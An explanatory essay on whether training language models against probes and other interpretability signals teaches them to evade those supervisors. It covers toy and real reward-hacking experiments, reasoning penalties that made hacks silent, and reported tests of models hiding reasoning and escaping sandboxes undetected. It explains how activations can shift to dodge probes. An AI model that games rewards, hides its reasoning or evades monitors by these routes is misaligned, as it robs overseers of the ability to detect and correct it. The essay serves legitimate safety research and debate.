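# Does Supervising a Network's Internals Rather Than Its Outputs Escape Optimization Pressure Against the Supervisor?

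## What it means to supervise a network's internals

Supervising a neural network's internals means training it with tools that read or change its internal computation, instead of judging only the text it produces. Every judge of outputs makes mistakes, and training a model against one tends to teach the model to exploit those mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether supervising internals escapes this problem or only moves it somewhere harder to see.

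### How a network learns

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces an answer by picking one token after another. Training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase in that parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how quickly. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on new examples.

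This training procedure does not distinguish between two changes inside the network that lower the loss equally, even if one solves the task and the other exploits a quirk of the data. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this underspecification and give it as their main reason for wanting to train on internals.

Developers use reinforcement learning for goals where nobody can write down the right answer in advance. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and the update makes answers with above-average reward more probable. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, such as a set of software tests, a person, or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts people's ratings. The gradient passes through the model's probabilities but not through the scorer, so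 the update depends on how well each answer scored and carries no direct information about what the score was based on. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes its input text through a stack of layers to produce output probabilities. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a mid-sized model, each list contains a few thousand numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

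Many concepts correspond to directions in that space. One way to find the direction for toxicity is to average the activations from a thousand toxic replies, average those from a thousand harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference points from harmless to toxic, and a new reply's position along that direction indicates how toxic it is. Adding a concept's direction to the activations also often makes the model express that concept. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) found this for many concepts but cautioned that some do not fit a single straight direction.

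A linear probe is a small classifier trained to find such a direction. For a list of activations *x* it computes *w · x + b*, where *w* holds one weight per dimension and *b* is a constant, and converts the result into a probability. Gradient descent fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples while the network stays fixed. Wehner and Fritz (2025) follow a typical procedure in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, reply to 500 toxic comments, and labelled each reply with an existing text classifier. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, fitted one probe to each of the model's 34 layers, and kept the best one, at layer 20. Although the probe takes activations as input, its training labels came from a text classifier, so it can inherit that classifier's errors.

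Wehner and Fritz chose the layer by AUC, the usual measure of a detector's quality. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1.0 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a detector below 0.5 tends to score good cases higher than bad ones. Because AUC measures only ranking, it can stay high even if every score falls below the alarm threshold.

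Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as measuring instruments, compared them to thermometers, and took care that they never influenced the network. Probes can still serve in that role. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The best ones did about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. However, probes trained on short prompts generalized badly to long ones.

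A working probe shows that the network holds some piece of information, but not that the network uses it. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a model that screens résumés may represent the applicant's gender internally without basing its decision on it.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its most familiar form in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way the developer did not intend.

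In a toy experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.0. The researchers deliberately added a flaw to the reward, which gave answers about colour another 0.1 for each of the filler words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". A monitor (any detector of unwanted behaviour) flagged the first three words but missed "indeed". Without the monitor, the model learned to use both "actually" and "indeed" often. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for flagged answers, the model settled on "indeed".

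*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) sets out a standard result that explains why such a small gap in the monitor matters. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.02 and the penalty for a flagged answer is 0.2, an answer with "indeed" gets 0.1 more reward than a plain one, so its odds against the plain answer grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. An answer with "actually" ends up 0.1 below the plain one, so its odds shrink by the same factor. If one in a hundred correct answers contains "indeed" at the start and the rest are plain, about three in five contain it at the optimum.

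The same thing happens with less trivial cheating. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model submits both a solution and the test that checks it. The model could cheat by substituting a test that always passes or by removing the check against using a number twice. The monitor caught every instance of the first cheat but none of the second. During reinforcement learning with a penalty on flagged answers, the first cheat vanished and the second rose from 1.6% of answers to about 26%. A developer who trusted the monitor might have concluded that the model no longer cheated. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail, so these figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

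Neither model needed any intention to deceive. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well with the supervisor, including behaviour that the supervisor wrongly approves. Researchers call this tendency optimization pressure against the supervisor. It is hard to avoid altogether. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that all model training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour.

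### What the supervisor reads, and what its verdict acts on

Any arrangement of this kind is defined by what the supervisor reads and what its verdict acts on. The supervisor can read the model's outputs, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, or the activations. Its verdict can act on the loss, the reward, the activations during training, or the choice of which parameters to update.

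| Supervisor reads | Acts on the loss | Acts on the reward | Acts on activations during training | Acts on the choice of parameters to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | – | Ordinary reward models | – | Gradient routing |
| Written reasoning | – | Penalties from a reasoning monitor | – | – |
| Activations | Probe penalties | Probe rewards | Preventative steering; concept ablation | – |

A probe penalty adds the probe's score to the loss. In Wehner and Fritz's version the total is

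total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (probability of toxicity according to the probe)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe itself stays fixed, but gradients pass through it into the network, so each update contains exact directions for moving the activations out of the probe's range. A probe reward gives the same kind of score to reinforcement learning as a bare number, with no gradient through the probe. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, rewarded a model in this way for correcting its own factual errors.

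Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, while concept ablation deletes a direction during training. Both fit the bottom row only loosely, because the developer usually reads activations beforehand to find the direction, though no judge scores individual answers after that. Gradient routing confines what the model learns from flagged examples to a set of parameters that the developer later removes. The table leaves out some related methods. Bhalla and colleagues, who sort techniques by where they intervene, also include filtering the training data and adding a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour.

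The phrase "supervising internals" therefore covers several different things. In Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the monitor is a simple program that reads text, and only the consequence of its verdict takes effect inside the network. With a probe reward, the monitor reads activations, but the model receives a number that any reward model could have produced. We can infer little about one method from results on the other until someone has tested both.

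Even the distinction between reading outputs and reading activations is less firm than the table suggests. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one commenter observed that a reward model with a linear final layer is basically a probe on that model's own last activations. The important difference is whose activations the judge reads. Training the language model changes neither the reward model nor a frozen copy of the starting model, which is where Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes. A frozen copy always computes the same activations for a given text, so the probe always returns the same score. In effect, such a probe judges text using the model's own concepts.

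Even within a single method, a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be mediocre for training on it. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land, and penalized it for depending on the "background" direction in its activations. When they took that direction from the difference between group averages, accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst reached about 90%. When they instead used the direction of a probe fitted to the same data to detect the background, it reached only about 80%.

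### Two ways to fool a probe

Suppose a probe scores a model's answers for harmfulness, and training pushes the score down. The model may give the same harmful help in innocent-sounding words, much as the small model replaced "actually" with "indeed". Or the text may stay the same while the activations behind it shift to where the probe no longer detects them. Someone reading the text might notice the first change but could not notice the second.

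Researchers call either change obfuscation, provided the unwanted behaviour remains. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal and gradient descent has no intentions. They also show that both routes come out of one calculation. Let the cost be the average probe score over the answers that the model writes. The parameters enter this average twice, since they determine which answers the model writes and also the activations from which the probe computes its score. The gradient of the cost accordingly has two parts:

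gradient = average of (score × gradient of the answer's log-probability) + average of (gradient of the score, with the answer held fixed)

The first part changes the text, and the second changes the activations for a given text. A probe reward uses only the first part, while a probe penalty on answers the model generates can use both. Wehner and Fritz applied their penalty to a fixed dataset, whose text the model could not change, so only the second part remained.

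Even without the second part, training can still change the activations. If the probe reads the model being trained, every update that changes the text also changes parameters that the activations depend on, so the probe's readings can shift too. Reading a frozen copy instead prevents this, but training can still optimize the text against the probe. When Fel and colleagues trained models for a long time on a harmlessness reward from a frozen copy, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, all with low harmfulness scores.

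In all these cases, the supervisor makes a mistake when it approves unwanted behaviour. Any imperfect filter lets some through, and a fixed rate of such mistakes may be tolerable. The rate rises if training updates favour the behaviour that gets through. A penalty in the loss or the reward has this effect directly, because missed cheating scores better than detected cheating. Gradient routing leaves the reward alone, but an answer that the monitor misses still earns its reward and trains all the trainable parameters. Steering and ablation involve no score to exploit, though a network might learn a way around them. The question for each arrangement is whether training makes missed bad behaviour more common in the finished model, at the expense of equally bad behaviour that the supervisor catches and of honest behaviour.

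## The case against ever training on internals

Some writers and researchers think developers should never train a model on a monitor's assessment of its internals, because they expect training to favour whatever the monitor misses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave this position its name in his March 2025 essay "The Most Forbidden Technique". The technique is training a model with the tools of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

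Suppose a model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can analyse M with a technique T. Mowshowitz would allow training only on the output: "Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, quotes this core argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The developer needs T to detect misbehaviour, but training on T teaches the model to defeat it, so the developer loses the ability to detect misbehaviour where it matters most.

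M includes the written reasoning as well as the activations, so Mowshowitz rules out penalties from a reasoning monitor as well as penalties and rewards from a probe. His wording would also cover steering and ablation during training, but his reason fits those methods less well because they involve no score that a model could improve by hiding something.

### Why the pressure reaches the tool

Byrnes also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, who made a similar argument in 2022. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect, because both lower the detector's score.

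Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the naive plan this argument opposes. A developer finds the concept of dishonesty inside a model and punishes the model for using it, hoping to produce one that can hardly consider lying. But the rest of training still rewards the model for completing tasks, and lying helps with some of them. The model can avoid the punishment and still lie when it helps if the concept moves to another direction in activation space or spreads over several.

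The network has plenty of room for such a move. Changing the activations in a direction orthogonal to a linear probe's weights *w* doesn't change the probe's score, and a 4,000-dimensional space has 3,999 independent directions with this property. Training won't necessarily use them, because the later layers would have to learn to read the concept from its new location, and becoming honest might require a smaller change to the network.

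Byrnes calls Mowshowitz's argument "100% right" for language models but suggests two possible exceptions. The first is a tool so good that it could detect every bad thought, which he considers a long shot. The second is the human brain. People feel compassion for a friend they believe to be suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to the content of beliefs. In his account, the brain corrects beliefs by prediction and desires by reward, in separate places. Reward therefore does not push beliefs towards a form that the reward system cannot read. A language model has no such separation, so one update can change both what the model does and what the tool reads.

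Byrnes later added a correction that weakens his exception. If a deceptive plan that sets off no alarm turns up by chance, it earns reward, and the system repeats it more often. Separating beliefs from desires removes the direct push to create such a plan, but reward still selects the plan once it exists. The toy model in the previous section came to rely on "indeed" through the same kind of selection.

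### Nothing further upstream

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda warned against holding work on internals to a higher standard of rigour than other work, since all training optimizes some proxy. A commenter replied that internals deserve different treatment because of their place in the causal chain.

A model's activations produce its written reasoning, and the reasoning shapes its answer. A developer who trains on answers can check the result by looking at the two earlier stages, the reasoning and the activations. If the developer trains on the activations instead and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the model may have improved, or its activations may now hide the problem, and there is no earlier stage to check. The developer has lost what the commenter calls a held-out detector, one that played no part in the training.

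Suppose a probe passes 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones. Before anyone trains against the probe, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is honest by 9.5. If training against it teaches the models that remain deceptive to pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. The training may still have made honest models more common, but the developer can no longer learn that from this probe.

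Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Machine-learning researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as a test set, to check that a model has learned the task and not just memorized the answers. Amodei proposed treating interpretability as the test set for alignment, and ordinary methods such as training on human ratings as the training set. For production models, he argued that developers should be "very hesitant" to train on what interpretability tools show, since doing so destroys the independence of the signal. He also advised against consulting the tools too often during one run, because each adjustment developers make in response leaks a little of the test into the training.

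Amodei expects this second leak to be much slower, and a rough count supports him. A pass-or-fail audit gives the developer at most one bit of information, so ten audits give at most ten bits. A probe that scores 500 answers at each of 1,000 training steps produces half a million numbers, all of which affect the model. His position is milder than Mowshowitz's, since "very hesitant" allows exceptions and he limits the advice to production models.

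The case depends on the test set being worth protecting. As evidence, Amodei described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. The exercise shows that such tools can help an investigation, but not that the teams would have failed without them.

Critics have applied the same reasoning to Goodfire, an interpretability company that proposes to break each training update into meaningful components and choose which ones to apply. They object that this works only if the developer can identify and correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the optimization pressure moves into the uninterpreted parts. According to Amodei, Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in a mid-sized commercial model by 2025, but he thought that even a small model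 might contain a billion or more. On those numbers, researchers had mapped about 3% at best. The uninterpreted parts matter less if they are unrelated to the trait in question, but a developer can't be sure of that without knowing what they contain.

### Why a rule and not case-by-case judgement

Deciding each case on the evidence, rather than ruling out such training entirely, would require AI companies to wait for that evidence, and the commenter who made the upstream argument doubted that they would. He said companies assume that a useful method causes no obfuscation until somebody proves that it does, which he called an inverted burden of proof. He pointed out that Anthropic had at first optimized against written reasoning, and that OpenAI needed a whole paper to establish that this causes obfuscation. Even after that, he said, OpenAI went on using a related method without measuring its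 effect. He expected companies to do the same with any technique that seemed to cure reward hacking by training on internals.

Nanda answered that outsiders can easily do the research that shows obfuscation, and that he would probably assign it to a junior researcher himself. That is true for models that outsiders can train, but their research helps less with a company's own training runs, which only the company can examine.

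The two sides also disagreed about how soon these methods would matter. Nanda thought the complexity of frontier companies' training systems would keep them from using the methods for some time. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take at most a few days of work. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected companies to avoid it unless the gain was significant, because mistakes in a large training run are expensive. If the commenter's estimate is right, engineering difficulty offers little protection, and keeping these methods out of use would depend more on a shared norm.

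### What happened to written reasoning

The best-known evidence for the ban concerns models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models rewarded for satisfying a monitor of their reasoning learned to fool the monitor. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak said more generally that using such a monitor as a reward model compromises a developer's ability to monitor the reasoning at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this kind of monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

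More recent figures come from a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The measurements are in Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Cheng (2026) reproduces the passage containing them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run did not contribute to any production model.

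During training, the features of the model's solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Counting those words would therefore have wrongly suggested a great improvement. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Since the reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of the hacks, most of the 61% drop in vocabulary would come from sparser or milder wording, and the penalty would have weakened the check but not eliminated it.

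Google also looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the penalty's effect on hacking itself, because reinforcement learning often increases reward hacking without any penalty on the reasoning, and the passage that Cheng reproduces does not give a figure for hacking in the comparison run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

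Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had an unusually strong ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Nobody knew about this weakness when Google released the model, because the test for it did not exist yet.

### From text to activations

Penalties from a reasoning monitor and rewards from a probe both favour answers that the monitor or probe fails to catch. Models fine-tuned with a reward for evading simple activation monitors have learned to do so, which shows that evasion is possible. But ordinary training does not reward evasion directly, and a model can also lower a probe's score by behaving well.

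Activations also differ from text in a way that makes it uncertain how far Google's figures apply to them. A model can carry out a step that it leaves out of its written reasoning, but any information it uses has to be present in its activations in some form, however hard it is to read. Training against a probe can therefore change how the model encodes that information, but cannot remove it while the model still uses it. This gives a developer some hope of finding the information again with a different tool, which advocates of the ban tend to overlook. The developer would need to have such a tool and know what to look for.

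In the discussion under his post, Nanda argued instead that the history is a reason not to settle the question about activations by analogy. Before anyone ran the experiments, he wrote, it was not obvious that training on final answers would be fine and training on written reasoning would not, since both look like model outputs. He also thought that training on internals risked less than training on written reasoning. Anyone can read written reasoning, and it had clearly proved useful, whereas the only important use shown for internals by February 2026 was detecting misuse, and he had no lie detector that he trusted.

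Waiting is easier to reverse than training on internals, which favours caution. A developer who holds off today can start next year, when better evidence is available. But if training on internals damages the tools used to inspect them, the developer can get the old check back only by returning to an earlier copy of the model and losing everything it has learned since. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how much harm waiting does, which is considerable if the model has a serious fault that no other method can remove.

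### The checks downstream are weakening

Nanda assumed in the comparison that written reasoning was the more useful check, but late in 2026 that check began to look less dependable. In May, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, had warned that oversight might become harder. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, based that warning partly on interviews with 25 experts. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

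A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's main figures. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing has less need to reveal its plans in text.

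AISI also asked models to keep specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models keep content out of their reasoning in normal use.

In a third experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and tested a monitor with access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

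OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers an explanation for part of the trend. It found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The paper concluded that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and it has so far relied partly on written reasoning for that monitorability.

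In the upstream argument, actions and written reasoning are the two stages that follow the activations, and both now give less warning than they did. That makes the activations more valuable as the last place to look, so a developer who trains on them risks more than in early 2025, when Mowshowitz wrote his essay. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. For now, a ban on training on activations would mostly protect tools that researchers still have to build.

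OpenAI's findings also show a limit of the ban. Ordinary progress in training is making written reasoning less informative, even where nobody trains against a reasoning monitor. The same could happen to activations, and then keeping them out of training would only slow the loss of the last check, not prevent it.

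## The case for training on internals under conditions

If ordinary progress makes activations harder to read anyway, a ban on training with them protects less than it seems to, and the benefits it rules out matter more. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues for research into those benefits, but says he does not know whether using such methods on frontier models would do more good than harm.

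By convention, developers train freely on behaviour, avoid training on written reasoning and mostly ignore internals. Since all three are proxies, Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the lines there. Whether training ruins a given proxy is an empirical question, so a ban that applies only to training on internals needs evidence about internals. This doesn't fully answer the upstream argument. His stronger argument concerns goals that cannot be expressed in terms of outputs.

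Suppose one model declines to cheat because it cares about doing the task properly, and another declines because it has recognized a test. A judge that reads only their answers must score them equally, because the answers are identical. The developer could try to build a test the second model fails to recognize, but if the belief "this is a test" shows up in the activations, training could act on it directly. Nanda gives two goals of this kind. One is that a model acts for the right reasons, and the other is that it does not behave well only because it knows someone is training or watching it.

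*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) adds a reason to train on signals from a network's internals instead of editing the network by hand. Finding a direction that is active when a model believes it is reward hacking is very hard, but rewiring the network to remove the tendency to reward hack is much harder. Researchers who can only detect a trait will probably have to train the network to change it.

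### The easiest path

Nanda's main condition rests on the observation that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If a model can do well on a task only by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model could also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the intervention "only needs to be more robust than that alternative is dispreferred". In other words, it works if

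difficulty of getting around the intervention > extra difficulty of learning the wanted behaviour

A developer might train a model on programming tasks and lower the reward when a probe detects cheating. On a solvable task, the model can improve its score by writing correct code or by cheating in a way the probe misses, so the probe only has to make undetected cheating harder to learn than correct code. If a task has a faulty test that no correct program passes, cheating is the only way to earn the reward, and the probe has to detect every form of cheating that training produces.

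For this reason Nanda expects the methods to work best where a model could learn either of two lessons from the training data and the developer wants to favour one. His example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes broadly malicious. The narrow lesson also fits the data, so a modest push might be enough to keep the model from learning the broad one. He reports that concept ablation seems to work this way to some extent.

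Nobody can measure either side of the inequality in advance, so the condition can be made to fit any result afterwards. If the probe survived, for example, one can say that the wanted behaviour must have been easier to learn. The balance can also change during a run. A model that has learned to solve the easy problems honestly still has to train on the hard ones, where undetected cheating may be the only way to get reward. A short experiment could therefore satisfy the condition while a longer one on the same tasks violates it.

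### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Tom McGrath, the chief scientist of Goodfire, proposes a more ambitious use of internals, which he calls intentional design, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what each example would teach the model and choose which of those lessons it learns.

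He illustrates it with a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics and also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction gets a label such as "pirate speech", based on the texts that activate it. Every concept then receives a score:

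score = average over tokens of (strength of the concept × (direction of the concept · gradient of the loss at that token's activations))

The score estimates how the loss would change if the model expressed the concept slightly more strongly. If the loss would fall, training on the text will tend to strengthen the concept. In the pirate example, training would strengthen arithmetic and pirate speech, but also an encouraging tone and a habit of starting sentences with "So". A developer could keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. McGrath imagines a language model making this choice for every training example, guided by written principles.

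Discarding a lesson is the hard part. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the network learns pirate speech another way. McGrath calls this fighting backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients. He recommends changing the lessons in the data so that training no longer favors the unwanted one.

McGrath gives inoculation prompting as an example in *Don't Fight Backprop* (March 2026), The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. In this method, the developer tells the model during training that it may exploit flaws in its tasks. When the model does so, it is following its instructions, so the update is less likely to teach it to ignore them. In terms of Nanda's inequality, this makes the wanted behaviour easier to learn rather than making the intervention harder to break.

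There is little evidence for intentional design in this full sense. The essay says algorithms for selecting among lessons exist but does not explain them. Goodfire's main published demonstration, the probe rewards of Prasad and colleagues, scores whole passages of text and does not select parts of a gradient. McGrath calls the decomposition "somewhat hacky", and it also depends on finding the right units. In the interview he points out that models arrange the days of the week in a connected shape, while a sparse autoencoder may represent them as seven unrelated concepts. A developer who wanted to change how a model treats all weekdays might then change only how it treats Monday.

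### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire has a financial stake in the answer. It announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that its contracts start in the seven figures. He also argued that the company has a reason to be careful, because it sells monitoring based on internals and would damage its own product if its training methods made models unreadable.

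In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, a critic asked McGrath whether he expected the leading AI companies to be among his main customers. McGrath thought it highly unlikely because there are only a few such companies, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could save money by building the technique itself. He said he would endorse using it in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong way to keep training from spoiling the tests.

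However, he declined to promise that Goodfire would never sell to these companies. He wrote that it might want to sell them monitoring tools, and that a technique that actually made models safer would be worthless unless someone used it where it mattered. The critic replied that the most likely route was for a frontier company to buy Goodfire.

That reply looks more plausible after events in November 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and that OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that evaluate its models and safeguards on site. Both sources suggest an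 interest in diagnosing models, but they don't show that OpenAI trains on Goodfire's measurements. Still, Goodfire develops methods for training on internals and now also helps inspect a frontier developer's models, which makes it more important to keep the tools for training and inspection separate.

### Keeping some measures out of training

McGrath and his critic agreed that using different tools for training and testing might help. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they have to run on every example, and keeping more compute-intensive tools for a thorough test before release. One candidate for that test is an activation oracle, a model that answers natural-language questions about another model's activations. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts,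 so a change in the network that makes one fail might make several fail.

The idea also applies to outputs and written reasoning. A developer may train on any measure of good behaviour, as long as they keep other measures, uncorrelated with it, out of training for validation. This rule replaces a permanent ban on training on one type of evidence.

Two measures can be correlated because training against one degrades the other or, less obviously, because they have the same blind spots from the start. Suppose a probe used in training and a second probe held in reserve each catch 900 of 1,000 bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, the reserve probe catches about 90 of the 100 answers that the training probe misses. If both miss the same 100 answers, it catches none of them. After training, most of the remaining bad answers are likely to be ones the training probe misses, so the reserve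 probe's overall detection rate of 90% is a poor guide to its value as a check. The developer needs to know how often it catches the answers that the training probe misses.

Supporters of the rule think it suits probes better than monitors of written reasoning. A developer can hold back probes that read other layers or learned from other data. But if training moves a plan out of the written reasoning altogether, no monitor of that reasoning can find it. They add that people could never read raw activations, so a probe penalty does not damage anything human auditors relied on.

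That last point is weaker now than it was in early 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and deployment, and that its investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey describes the team's priorities, not the accuracy of its tools, but auditors who use activations this way could lose evidence they rely on.

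Another fallback is to preserve an earlier model. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that a company run its evaluations on the version from before any training on internals, and keep that version as widely available as the new one. It proposes this because the danger builds up over repeated rounds of training, as new bad behaviours appear and only those that the tools miss survive. Training on internals can't have distorted evaluations of the old version, but those evaluations can't reveal faults that the model acquired later.

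### Which traits to train on

Nanda also suspects that the risk depends on the trait being trained. He would worry little about using internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's language and culture. Training for safety seems more dangerous to him because trying to prevent reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. Balsam similarly would not recommend using these methods today to make a model less deceptive. Goodfire works on problems such as invented facts, where researchers can check the results carefully and mistakes do little harm.

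This caution is in tension with the main argument for training on internals. Nanda's best examples of goals that outputs cannot express, such as acting for the right reasons, are closely related to honesty. Under the conditional view, developers are therefore freest to train on internals for traits they can often judge from outputs anyway, and must be most cautious with the traits for which they most need internals.

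One way to choose which traits to train against is to ask how easily a model can hide the relevant feature from the tool without harming its reasoning, and how strongly training rewards it for keeping the feature. Staying switched on helps a model achieve almost any goal, so training strongly favours a learned tendency to avoid shutdown, and training against a linear probe probably would not remove it. An early habit of taking shortcuts that the model does not need is a better target, especially if the tool reads something that the model's reasoning depends on. Anyone who trains on an interpretability tool should first be able to explain why the features it reads are harder to change than the misbehaviour.

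A network can hide even an indispensable feature from an interpretability tool if the rest of the network can easily learn to read that feature in a new form. A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggested that people cannot easily suppress their knowledge of what others feel, because it is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that usefulness does not prevent the failure he worries about, since the accurate knowledge could remain while becoming invisible to the tool. The tool's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to change a feature's form, which researchers would have to measure for each feature.

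### Reward models as a precedent

In one sense, developers have trained on activations for years. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes how they usually build a reward model. They start with a trained language model, whose last component turns the final activations into about 50,000 numbers, one for each possible token. They replace that component with one that produces a single number, then train the modified model to give higher numbers to the answers people prefer. The new component computes a weighted sum of activations, as a linear probe does.

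The commenter who raised this comparison under Nanda's post concluded that adding a probe to the reward is feasible, and that nothing very bad had happened to interpretability from using reward models. The first conclusion follows, but the second is reassuring only about a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, not one that reads the model being trained.

The comparison does create a problem for a broadly worded ban, because a rule against every reward computed from activations would also forbid ordinary reward models, which few people propose banning. A workable ban has to depend on which network's activations the reward is computed from and whether training can change them.

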